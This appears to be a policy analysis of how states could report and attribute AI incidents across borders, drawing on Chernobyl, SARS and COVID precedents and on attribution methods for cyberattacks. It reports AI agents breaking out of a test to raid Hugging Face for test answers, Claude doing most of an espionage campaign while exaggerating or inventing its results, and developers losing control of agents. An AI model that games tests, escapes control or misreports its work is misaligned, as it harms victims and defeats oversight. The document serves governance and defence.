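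They could have started sooner, because some of the authority's permanent stations had recorded a rise on Sunday. The authority began collecting the stations' data systematically only after the alarm at Forsmark, so the readings went unread for a day. Anthropic's transcripts similarly went unread for months.

According to the website Swedes in the States, Swedish diplomats asked Moscow whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials first denied it. The site says the Soviet government admitted the accident after Sweden presented its evidence and warned that it would file an alert with the IAEA. This exchange is less well documented than the measurements, but it fits the timing, since the Kyiv Post reports that Moscow confirmed the accident late that same night.

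Western observers suggested that the Soviet Union might have said nothing about Chernobyl if the radiation had not reached Scandinavia, according to a 1986 RFE/RL radio text, *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*. They had in mind the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym in the Urals. The fallout from that explosion came down inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow did not admit the disaster until 1989.

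### SARS, COVID-19 and Omicron

SARS appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. China broke no international rule by staying silent, since SARS was not on the old list of three diseases. WHO heard rumours and asked about them, and on February 11, 2003 China reported 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who took the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The Chinese government went on understating the number of cases in Beijing until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that the city's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted. About 8,100 people fell ill worldwide and 774 died.

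By December 2019 China did have a duty to report, and a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan plainly met the test in Annex 2. Yet Beijing did not notify WHO, which learned of the cluster on December 31 from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and from ProMED, an online service that circulates disease reports. WHO asked for verification on January 1 and received information on January 3, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence in the first days of January, but it became public only on January 11, when a Shanghai team released it on its own initiative. Officials confirmed on January 20 that the virus was passing between people, and WHO declared an emergency on January 30.

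This was still much faster than in 2003, when the first report took about three months. The new rules and the online services that made a cluster of this size hard to hide were probably both partly responsible. But even a perfect notification would not have been enough by itself, because many governments did little in February even after WHO had declared the emergency.

South Africa's scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the coronavirus, later called Omicron, in samples from November 2021, and the country complied with the Regulations by reporting it to WHO on November 24. Britain announced a halt to flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the European Union and the United States followed with their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these measures punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch officials later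 found Omicron in samples from November 19 and 23, so it was in Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions after three weeks and the United States after five.

The Regulations allow countries to go beyond WHO's advice in this way if they can justify it. The recent amendments barely changed that article, so a government in South Africa's position would have little more protection today.

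### What a government gains by keeping quiet

An early report costs the country that makes it something at once, while concealment costs nothing unless somebody finds out. Let *C* be what a government expects to lose by reporting, in trade, tourism and reputation. Let *P* be the extra price it pays if others catch it hiding the event, and *q* the chance that they do. Reporting costs *C* for certain, and concealment costs *q* × (*C* + *P*) on average. A government that cares only about its own losses will therefore report when

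*q* > *C* / (*C* + *P*).

If a failed cover-up would hurt a government three times as much as an honest report, the government is better off reporting only when the chance of discovery, *q*, is above one in three. Ministers don't calculate this explicitly, but Kyshtym and Chernobyl fit the formula well. The Soviet government was equally secretive both times, but *q* was close to zero after Kyshtym and close to one by the Monday afternoon after Chernobyl.

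Other cases fit this pattern less well. South Africa's scientists were used to publishing what they found, and probably nobody considered the possible loss of flights beforehand. In China, local officials knew first, and they had reason to fear their superiors in Beijing more than anything WHO might do. A national government can also fail to report an outbreak because local officials have not told it.

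A country loses less by reporting an incident if other countries help it. WHO's members have been negotiating an annex to their new Pandemic Agreement under which countries that share samples of a dangerous germ would receive part of the benefits, such as vaccines. They had not finished by May 2026, and WHO describes the annex as critical to opening the agreement for signature.

The chance of discovery is probably low for AI incidents. Australia and at least two of Anthropic's victims apparently learned of the intrusions only from the companies responsible. Reporting an incident could also do the country serious harm, because other countries might block the company's models, as they blocked South Africa's flights, and AI companies matter a great deal to their home countries' economies. If both assumptions hold, a selfish government would report a blackout but not a quiet intrusion.

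OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the intrusions, which is some evidence that a country would tell the others. But nobody had been hurt, and neither company was admitting anything on behalf of a state.

Of the three quantities, *C* may be the easiest to change. Governments could agree in advance that a prompt notice will not by itself lead to a ban on the model, and that any restriction will lapse after a fixed number of days unless evidence supports it. In a similar arrangement, aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and Gomez and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI.

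### Which AI incidents a state would have to report

A duty also needs a trigger as definite as the one in Annex 2. Gomez and colleagues took 27 candidate considerations from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other fields, and reduced them to eight criteria. The criteria sort each incident into one of the three outcomes described in the first section: escalate, alert or discard.

Suppose a Canadian AI company runs its own agent to reschedule shipping containers for a customer. Its engineers find that the agent has obtained a password for a Chilean port's booking system. The agent is still logged in from a rented server they cannot find, but no cargo has moved.

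| Criterion | Question | The port incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help to cause the event, and how confident is that finding? | Yes, with high confidence, because the company has the agent's records |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of case, for example because it is military? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Has a model helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone taken a model's weights, or has the developer lost control? | Yes, the developer has lost control |
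| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they belong together? | Possibly, if other agents have used stray passwords in the same way |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? | Not yet |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes, since the port is in Chile and the server could be anywhere |
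| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | Yes, if other ports use the same software |

Under the third criterion, the case escalates on Monday, before anything has gone wrong at the port. If the engineers had found the server and stopped the agent within ten minutes, the near-miss criterion would have produced an alert instead. If the agent had belonged to the Canadian navy, under a law that exempts military systems, the case would have ended at the second criterion and no one would have been notified.

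Current laws would probably not require a report on the Monday, even if they applied to this company, because no harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues find that nearly all the reporting triggers in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only after harm has occurred. The only clear exception they name is SB 53's clause on a model that deceives its developer.

They argue for an earlier trigger when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the dangerous behaviour and its results. The last condition applies to most incidents abroad, because the developer has the transcript and the victim sees the damage. They model this on the list of diseases that a state must report from the first case.

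They then tried the criteria on ten documented incidents and variations of them:

- Five escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude, sexual deepfakes made in bulk with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian-funded influence campaign, and a Russian-linked network's effort to plant propaganda in the data that chatbots learn from.
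- Two produced alerts: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.
- The other three dropped out: an alleged ricin plot in India where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to pick targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

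The people who wrote the criteria also chose the test incidents and judged the results, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. Only the incident in which the agent targeted the maintainer involved loss of control, and nobody has identified that agent's operator or model. The test shows how the criteria sort cases, but not whether a government would send the notice.

Gomez and colleagues deliberately left out intent. Officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and the health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This is a sound choice for incidents between states. If the duty to notify covered only accidents, the state of origin would have to determine intent before it could warn anyone, and every notice would also be a claim of innocence.

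The first criterion, proof of AI involvement, is harder to defend. Doubt about AI's role was enough to end the matter in the ricin case, whereas under the health rules an unknown cause is a reason to go on to the four questions. Nobody outside OpenAI recognised the posts on the Graz wiki as the work of AI agents for about three months, so a duty that begins with proof of AI involvement would often begin too late. It would be better for an unexplained intrusion to meet the criterion if it shows signs of automation. That would mean more false alarms, and officials who get hundreds of them a week will stop reading them.

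### Where the comparison breaks down

No international body does for AI incidents what the WHO does for outbreaks. The WHO collects rumours, asks governments difficult questions and warns other countries, so a small country need not accuse a large one by itself. The EU's AI Office does part of this job, but only under EU law, and the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 includes only those two countries. A new agency would take years to set up, but a duty to warn other states could take effect without one. Under the nuclear convention, states can warn each other directly, using a list of contacts who are available at all times. However, nobody in such a system is responsible for challenging a denial. Sweden could challenge the Soviet Union's denial in 1986 because it had its own evidence.

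That evidence was physical. Any competent laboratory that measured the same air filter would have got much the same result, and once the sequence of the COVID-19 virus was public, laboratories everywhere could test for it. An AI agent leaves commands, text and network addresses, which a person could have typed or forged. Two hostile governments have no agreed sample that both could test. Published descriptions can still help people find further traces, as they helped the volunteers who searched for more sites like the Graz wiki. A find like theirs is enough to justify questioning another government, but not to disprove its denial.

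Evidence about an incident is usually on a company's servers. A health ministry hears about outbreaks from hospitals and laboratories that it runs or regulates, but Washington could hardly have warned Australia in June 2026 about an intrusion that OpenAI may not have noticed. The nuclear convention is a partial model, since private companies run many reactors and their governments make them report accidents at home. Governments could require the same of AI developers and have the office that receives the reports forward them abroad. This requirement would not help with a downloaded open-weight model. A company can also tell the victim directly, as OpenAI eventually did in Australia, but if the affected state suspects an attack, it will want to hear from the other government.

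The government of the country where the incident began may have secrets to protect. To notify others, it might have to admit that its intelligence service built the agent, or reveal how capable a laboratory's unreleased model is. States left nuclear weapons out of the 1986 duty to report nuclear accidents for similar reasons, and some have preferred a false story to an embarrassing notice, as the Soviet Union did over the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. But a military agent that escapes control is the kind other countries are most likely to mistake for an attack, so its owner has a strong reason to notify them. A short notice modelled on the nuclear one could give the time, the systems at risk and the addresses to block, and say that the cause is still under investigation, without describing the agent's design or mission. However, a state that had launched a deliberate attack could send the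 same notice.

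## Tracing an AI agent to a model, an operator and a state

An affected state that receives a notice like that, or none at all, will want its own evidence about who was behind the event. Investigators can work step by step from the machine to the model, the operator and any state behind the operator, because finding one usually helps them see where to look for the next.

| Rung | What the investigator asks | Who usually has the evidence |
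|---|---|---|
| Machine | Which computers did the agent act from? | The victim, and the companies that rent out the computers or carry the traffic |
| Model | Which AI model chose the actions? | The developer, if the model runs on its servers |
| Operator | Who started the agent, and what did they tell it to do? | The operator, and in part the developer, through account and payment records |
| State | Did a government direct the operator, or knowingly let it go ahead? | Intelligence services, if anyone |

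It is easy to blame a government too early. Knowing that the traffic came from a machine in Singapore, or that the agent ran on a Chinese model, does not identify the operator, let alone a government. There may also be no state behind the incident, as when a private company's agent gets loose by accident, but that is very hard to prove from a server's records.

Attribution becomes less certain at each step from machine to model, operator and state. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that they have the right machine. If they do, they are 90% sure of the model. If the model is also right, they are 80% sure of the operator, and if that is right too, 70% sure that a government gave the orders. Each conclusion is likely given the ones before it, but the chance that all four are correct is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 48%. Real investigations don't produce such precise percentages, and sometimes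 an intercepted phone call is direct evidence that a government gave the orders.

### How investigators trace human hackers

Investigators of ordinary hacking also trace an incident to an operator and a state, though they have no model to identify. For *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), Rid and Buchanan interviewed people who do this work in companies and governments. They argue that attribution is a matter of degree and that cases should not be treated as either solved or unsolvable. They divide the work into three layers.

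Specialists on the technical layer study log files, malicious code and network addresses to work out how the intruder got in. Analysts on the operational layer combine those findings with other information, such as the political situation and the preparation the intrusion must have needed, and weigh competing explanations. Senior officials on the strategic layer ask who did it and why, and look for weak points in the analysts' reasoning. Information can also flow downwards, as when technicians use a spy's tip to decide where to look.

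Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how a technical finding can shorten the list of suspects. Its makers needed hard-to-get details of the Iranian machines and centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Few governments could have obtained both, and probably no private group could.

Much of the other evidence comes from human habits. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the hackers' servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the alias "cpyy" to a man whose online photo album showed military hats and the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake, but investigators use them anyway because even careful attackers make mistakes.

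Evidence from the victim's computers rarely reveals a motive, so the higher levels of attribution depend on other sources. In 1998, investigators discovered that intruders were copying files from American military and research networks, a case known as Moonlight Maze. The Pentagon also used intercepted communications, informants and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which might show whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. With this evidence, investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few states without large intelligence services can do this, so a small affected state would probably have to rely on an ally's word.

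Rid and Buchanan also warn that investigators tend to find the culprit they expected. They suggest that a separate team can repeat the whole analysis if the stakes are high enough. That takes time, and they accept that in a serious case political events may move faster than the investigation.

### Naming a culprit

A public accusation is a separate, political decision. A government may be sure who attacked it and keep quiet to protect an informant or avoid a quarrel. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, asks when states should speak, and thinks the question matters more now partly because states have become better at attribution. Rid and Buchanan want governments to state how sure they are and to publish more detail, so that outsiders can check the findings and add to them. US intelligence agencies grade their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, based on the quality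 of its sources and reasoning.

WannaCry, a program that locked files on computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment, began to spread on May 12, 2017. The US National Security Agency had linked it to North Korea with moderate confidence by mid-June, according to the Washington Post, but the White House did not publicly accuse North Korea until December, seven months later. The United States took slightly longer to accuse Russia over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine on June 27, 2017. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, and the CIA reached the same conclusion with high confidence in November, the Washington Post reported. Britain and the United States publicly accused the Russian military in February 2018.

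In both cases, the American government had an answer months before it made that answer public. It probably spent part of the delay strengthening the evidence and part coordinating public statements with allies.

The hackers who disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on February 9, 2018 planted false evidence pointing to North Korea. Their program, Olympic Destroyer, contained a small block of data of the kind that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the software they build. The block exactly matched one in a program by the North Korean group behind WannaCry. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed that it described older tools than the ones used to build Olympic Destroyer, so someone must have copied it in. Within weeks, American officials told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible, but the United States and Britain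 did not accuse it openly until October 2020.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The best-documented attempt to trace an AI agent that nobody had sent took nine days. OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test's answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

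| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | An intruder reaches its production systems | Does not know that its agents are involved |
| July 13 | The intrusion ends | Still does not know |
| July 16 | Announces that an autonomous AI agent broke in, says it does not know which model, and says it has told law enforcement | Can read the announcement like anyone else |
| July 17 | Receives an enquiry from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
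| July 19 | Has no new information about the culprit | Gets a security alert about its test agents, but sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already cancelled two of the stolen credentials OpenAI has found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | Comments on the finding | Publicly names its own models |

The sources disagree about some of these dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates OpenAI's first enquiry to July 16. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of July 18 and 19. OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to some earlier signals.

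On July 16, Hugging Face had some of the machines and knew that an AI agent had used them, but it could not identify the model or the operator. It suspected that someone had built the agent with tools for security research, which was close to the truth. The public still did not know who was responsible when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on July 20.

OpenAI had the records needed to trace the intrusion, but did not know that they concerned Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. The two companies then found that the same storage account appeared in both investigations, and that Hugging Face's evidence included the name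 of an OpenAI server. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the server name before the companies spoke, or how it had interpreted it.

So one company's routine request to another solved the case. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and both companies had reason to cooperate. An official in an affected state might have had the same server name for weeks with no one at OpenAI to ask about it. An outsider would also have found OpenAI's enquiry on July 17 hard to interpret, because both an innocent customer and a guilty one trying to learn how much the victim had found out would ask whether the breach had affected their data. There is no evidence that OpenAI knew of its involvement then, but a foreign government would have had only the company's word for that.

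Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said after the admission that he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. His company had already filed a complaint with the police, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw it. Forlini adds that Reuters had reported a disclosure to the FBI, which would not comment.

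Both companies were American, so no government had to decide whether a foreign power was attacking it. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had done the same, which he thinks would have been an international crisis. He gives no evidence for this, but the dates make it plausible. For at least four days after the announcement, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a foreign intelligence service as the attacker, and OpenAI did not yet know that it could rule one out.

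### Two campaigns that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. The intruders targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

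In this investigation, Anthropic knew from the start that the model was Claude, and it had the accounts and the instructions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" (quoted in SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, 2025), but its published report contains no evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. The report describes a well-funded, professional operation against targets of intelligence value, and signs that the intruders handed their access to other teams. All of that would fit a state, but also a contractor selling to several customers.

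Anthropic may have had better evidence and withheld it to protect its sources, as governments do. Rid and Buchanan would expect it to lose some credibility by doing so, and the loss is probably greater between states. A government that wanted to protest to Beijing would have had to rely on an American company's unexplained judgement or find its own evidence.

A hacker used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to steal data from the Mexican government over about a month, starting in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the evidence while searching for traces of hacking online. The hacker's long conversations with Claude, in Spanish, were publicly accessible. They showed what the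 hacker had asked for, what Claude had done, and that the hacker had turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck.

Investigators rarely get such good evidence about a model and its instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI both identified and banned accounts, but nobody has publicly named the hacker. Gambit's researchers don't believe that a foreign government was involved, but they have not attributed the theft to any group. Among the supposed victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

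The culprit in the Hugging Face case was much less obvious at the start, but investigators got further because the operator came forward. An operator whose agent has escaped by accident may be embarrassed or worried about lawsuits, but unlike a thief or a spy, it can hope for some understanding. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, though, and an operator that feared sanctions might well keep quiet about an accident.

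### What each kind of evidence is worth

Network addresses are usually the first clue, but they may point to someone uninvolved. The agent that broke into Hugging Face worked through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Anyone tracing the attack by network address would have reached Modal, and then a customer who had no part in it. Even after OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face had to correct its description of that application. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it with the name of a public hacking test.

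Addresses also become outdated quickly. Hugging Face described an intruder that moved between many short-lived machines. While stopping the attack, the company copied some of the agent's logs from the Modal application, and it later used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. A government would often have to get such logs from a computer in another country, with or without that country's help, before someone wiped the machine.

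Stolen credentials also mislead investigators, because they make the intruder look like the credentials' rightful owner. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, so some of the intrusion would have looked like those users' work. But credentials are very useful for matching one investigation with another. Two investigators who find the same stolen password are probably looking at the same intruder, and they can compare passwords without revealing much else. Even governments that distrust each other could do this.

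The agent may also leave statements about itself. The names that agents used on the Graz wiki pointed to the right company, but a model can be wrong about its own identity. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, often identified itself as ChatGPT. An agent may be even less reliable about its operator, because its only information about the operator is what the operator has told it. The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, and the hacker in Mexico claimed to be seeking a reward for finding flaws. If investigators had recovered only the agent's notes, they might have found a completely false account of its operator recorded as fact. Claude also exaggerated its results in the espionage campaign and sometimes made them up, so an agent's notes are not a dependable record of the damage either.

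Style of action is much less useful for identifying who is behind an agent, because agents lack the habits that gave away human hackers. An agent takes no meal breaks and has no personal photos for investigators to find. It can write in any major language and produce new code for every job, so investigators have fewer chances to find the same code in two attacks. The tools in the espionage campaign were mostly free security programs that anyone can download. Any remaining style comes largely from the model, so all of that model's customers share it. A person who approves the agent's steps does leave evidence of their working hours, but that evidence is in the developer's records, and the victim can hardly see it.

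An agent's targets may reveal more about its origin than its methods do. The intruder at Hugging Face browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored what a thief could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests. Forlini reports that whenever it sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. In hindsight, this behaviour suggests a model looking for the answers to a test, which would have narrowed the suspects to organisations that were testing models. However, an intelligence service interested in hacking tools might have opened the same datasets, and inferring intent from behaviour is a separate problem.

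Model fingerprinting is an attempt to identify a model from its output. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built LLMmap, a tool that sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. With eight questions, it could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on ordinary text from five leading chatbots, and it identified the right chatbot 97% of the time.

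Those results come from much easier conditions than a real intrusion. The victim mostly has the intruder's commands, which contain far less of a model's style than an essay does, and normally cannot question the intruder. The victim could plant a question in a file the agent is likely to read, and researchers have caught AI agents on decoy servers this way. But a careful operator can tell an agent to ignore planted questions. A forger can also instruct one model to imitate another.

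Fingerprinting is also less reliable if the model is unreleased, because outsiders have no sample to compare it with. A tool that must choose from a list of known models will pick the most similar one. OpenAI's report describes the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. A fingerprint might still have suggested OpenAI, because related models tend to write alike. But laboratories also train models on the output of competitors' models, which makes unrelated models write more alike too.

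The developer's logs are the best evidence if the developer runs the model itself. They link an account to every instruction and every action, and outsiders can't easily forge them. In the espionage case, they allowed Anthropic to notify organisations it had identified as targets. But the logs have limits, as the Mexican case shows. An account may be registered under a false name and paid for with a stolen credit card. The developer may also delete old records, or have no reason to check the relevant ones until a victim supplies a time and an address.

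Most affected states would have to get these logs from another country, usually the United States or China. The formal route is to request legal assistance from that country's government. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A company can volunteer the information much sooner, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, but it is then giving evidence about its own conduct. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. That should reassure an American victim. An unfriendly government would note that all three are American and might ask to see the logs itself. OpenAI would have commercial and security reasons to refuse.

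### Open-weight models

In each of these cases the developer had records, but there may be none when someone runs a downloaded open-weight model. If investigators established beyond doubt that the agent in a hospital network was Kimi K3, its developer, Moonshot AI, could truthfully answer that many people have copies and that it does not know which of them is responsible. Identifying the model would then not help investigators find the operator.

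On July 16, Hugging Face did not know whether its intruder was a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it could have traced the intrusion from its own records even if the model had been open-weight. When the operator is someone else, the developer of a hosted model can contradict an operator who lies or fill in for one who says nothing. An affected state loses that independent witness if the operator downloaded the model, because only the operator then knows what the instructions were.

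Other companies' records can sometimes fill the gap. Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them, and that company has account records. Large models need expensive computers, so a cloud provider may have billing records. But investigators would have to find the machine that was running the model, which may not be the one the agent acted from. A government or a well-funded gang can use its own computers instead. Operators can also retrain an open-weight model, which may make its fingerprint harder to recognize.

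False flags also become easier. The forger of Olympic Destroyer had to copy a North Korean clue into a Russian program, and the clue did not match the rest of the code. Someone who wants to cast suspicion on China can download a Chinese model and run it. Every trace of the model would be genuine, so a careful examination would only confirm that the model was Chinese.

A model's nationality reveals little about who is using it, as Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack by American models shows. The company, which is also American, first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers.

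OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon match the abilities the company's agents showed in July. Investigators would have to trace such an agent directly from the machine to its operator, as they do with human hackers, but with far fewer human habits as clues. If the operator kept silent, the wait would probably be closer to the seven months Washington took to attribute WannaCry than to the nine days at Hugging Face.

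## Telling an accident from sabotage or an attack

Suppose investigators trace an AI agent in their tax office's computers to a state-funded laboratory abroad, which started the agent on a well-known model. They would know whom to question, but not whether the intrusion was an attack, an accident or sabotage.

How a state responds depends heavily on whether it thinks the incident was an accident or an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former American officials and analysts discussed what to advise the president after a fictional cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody told them who was behind it. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They wanted China's help to lock down networks if the cause was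 a rogue AI agent that could spread. They doubted that the United States could do both. They asked for a way to find an agent's owner and, separately, a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

### What each reading would leave behind

Accident, sabotage, attack and criminal misuse should each produce somewhat different behaviour. The differences listed in the table below are judgements based on the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and on ordinary hacking, and nobody has tested them on a large set of AI incidents.

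| Sign | Accident | Sabotage | Attack | Criminal misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Whatever helps with the assigned task, however odd | Whatever the saboteur wants damaged, or whatever will most embarrass the developer | Systems of military, political or intelligence value | Anyone who can pay or whose data will sell |
| Use of what the agent took | It goes into the task, and then nothing happens | Often none, because the damage or the scandal is the purpose | Spies study it, or a government keeps the access for later | Sale, ransom or fraud |
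| Timing | Follows the operator's test or work schedule | May suit a third party's quarrel with the developer state | Often close to a dispute, an election or a military move | Nights and holidays, when few staff are at work |
| Harm to the developer state | Likely, since the agent pays no attention to nationality | Likely, and possibly the main aim | Little, unless the attack spreads by itself | Little, if the gang relies on being left alone at home |
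| Its government's conduct afterwards | Confused at first, then helpful | Investigates at home and may accuse someone else | Denies, delays, or sympathises without handing over records | Investigates the gang or shelters it |

In the first days, the targets are probably the most useful evidence of whether an incident was an accident or deliberate. How stolen material is used takes longer to emerge. Spies rarely do anything visible with a stolen file, so a month with no sign of use fits espionage as well as it fits an accident.

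The timing of an incident is weak evidence of an attack between rivals, because they are nearly always in some dispute when it happens. Harm inside the suspected state is better evidence of an accident, but a deliberate attack can also cause it. NotPetya, which Britain and the United States attributed to the Russian military, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, which made it look like a crime until analysts found that paying could not recover the files.

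A government's conduct is the easiest sign to misread, because an innocent government can look guilty when nobody has told it what happened. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered several of their own intrusions weeks or months late. If another state had asked Washington about them in the meantime, it might well have received an honest denial that later proved false.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent has entered the network of a weapons laboratory. The affected state is on bad terms with the country where the agent's operator is based. Before looking at what the agent did, its officials put the chance of an attack at 0.6, an accident at 0.3 and sabotage at 0.1. The numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out criminal misuse to keep the arithmetic short.

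The logs then show that the agent ignored the weapons designs and searched for the answers to a test of AI models, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Officials estimate how likely each cause was to produce that behaviour: 0.05 for an attack, 0.6 for an accident and 0.2 for sabotage. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, tells them to multiply each starting probability by its likelihood and divide by the total of the three products. For an attack, this is

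(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.23 ≈ 0.13.

| | Before the logs | Likelihood of the behaviour | After the logs | Likelihood if attackers readily imitate accidents | After the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Accident | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Sabotage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

With the first set of estimates, an attack goes from the most likely explanation to a fairly unlikely one. The last two columns use the same logs but assume that an attacker would readily imitate an accident, so the probability of seeing these logs if there was an attack is 0.4 instead of 0.05. An attack then remains the most likely explanation, and the logs hardly change the officials' views.

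The behaviour was twelve times as likely under an accident as under an attack in the first calculation, but only one and a half times as likely in the second, because the two differ in how easily someone could fake the evidence. Behaviour is stronger evidence of an accident when faking it would take an attacker more effort or defeat the attacker's purpose. An attacker could make an agent search for test answers by adding one sentence to its instructions. An attacker who came for the weapons designs would lose a lot by leaving them alone, but one who wanted to find out how quickly the laboratory would react would lose nothing.

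Publicity makes an escape by a test agent easier to fake. In June 2026, few people outside the AI companies knew what one looks like from the victim's side. After accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion were published, anyone could copy the pattern, so by December the same logs would be weaker evidence of an accident than they would have been in June.

Officials can also easily count the same evidence twice. An attacker who wrote the agent's instructions would have controlled its notes, its choice of files and its search terms, so an official who treats these as three independent signs of an accident will be far too confident. A record that a different party made before the incident, such as a cloud company's bill for the test, adds more than a second or third sign from the agent.

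Two officials can also read the same logs and disagree in good faith. An official who initially put the probability of an attack at 0.9, an accident at 0.08 and sabotage at 0.02 would revise the probability of an attack to about 0.46 using the first set of likelihoods and 0.87 using the second.

### Reading a plan into an accident

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied where such starting beliefs come from and how they go wrong. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) uses diplomatic history and some psychology experiments to set out 14 hypotheses about how governments misread one another. Several predict that officials will mistake an accident for a plan.

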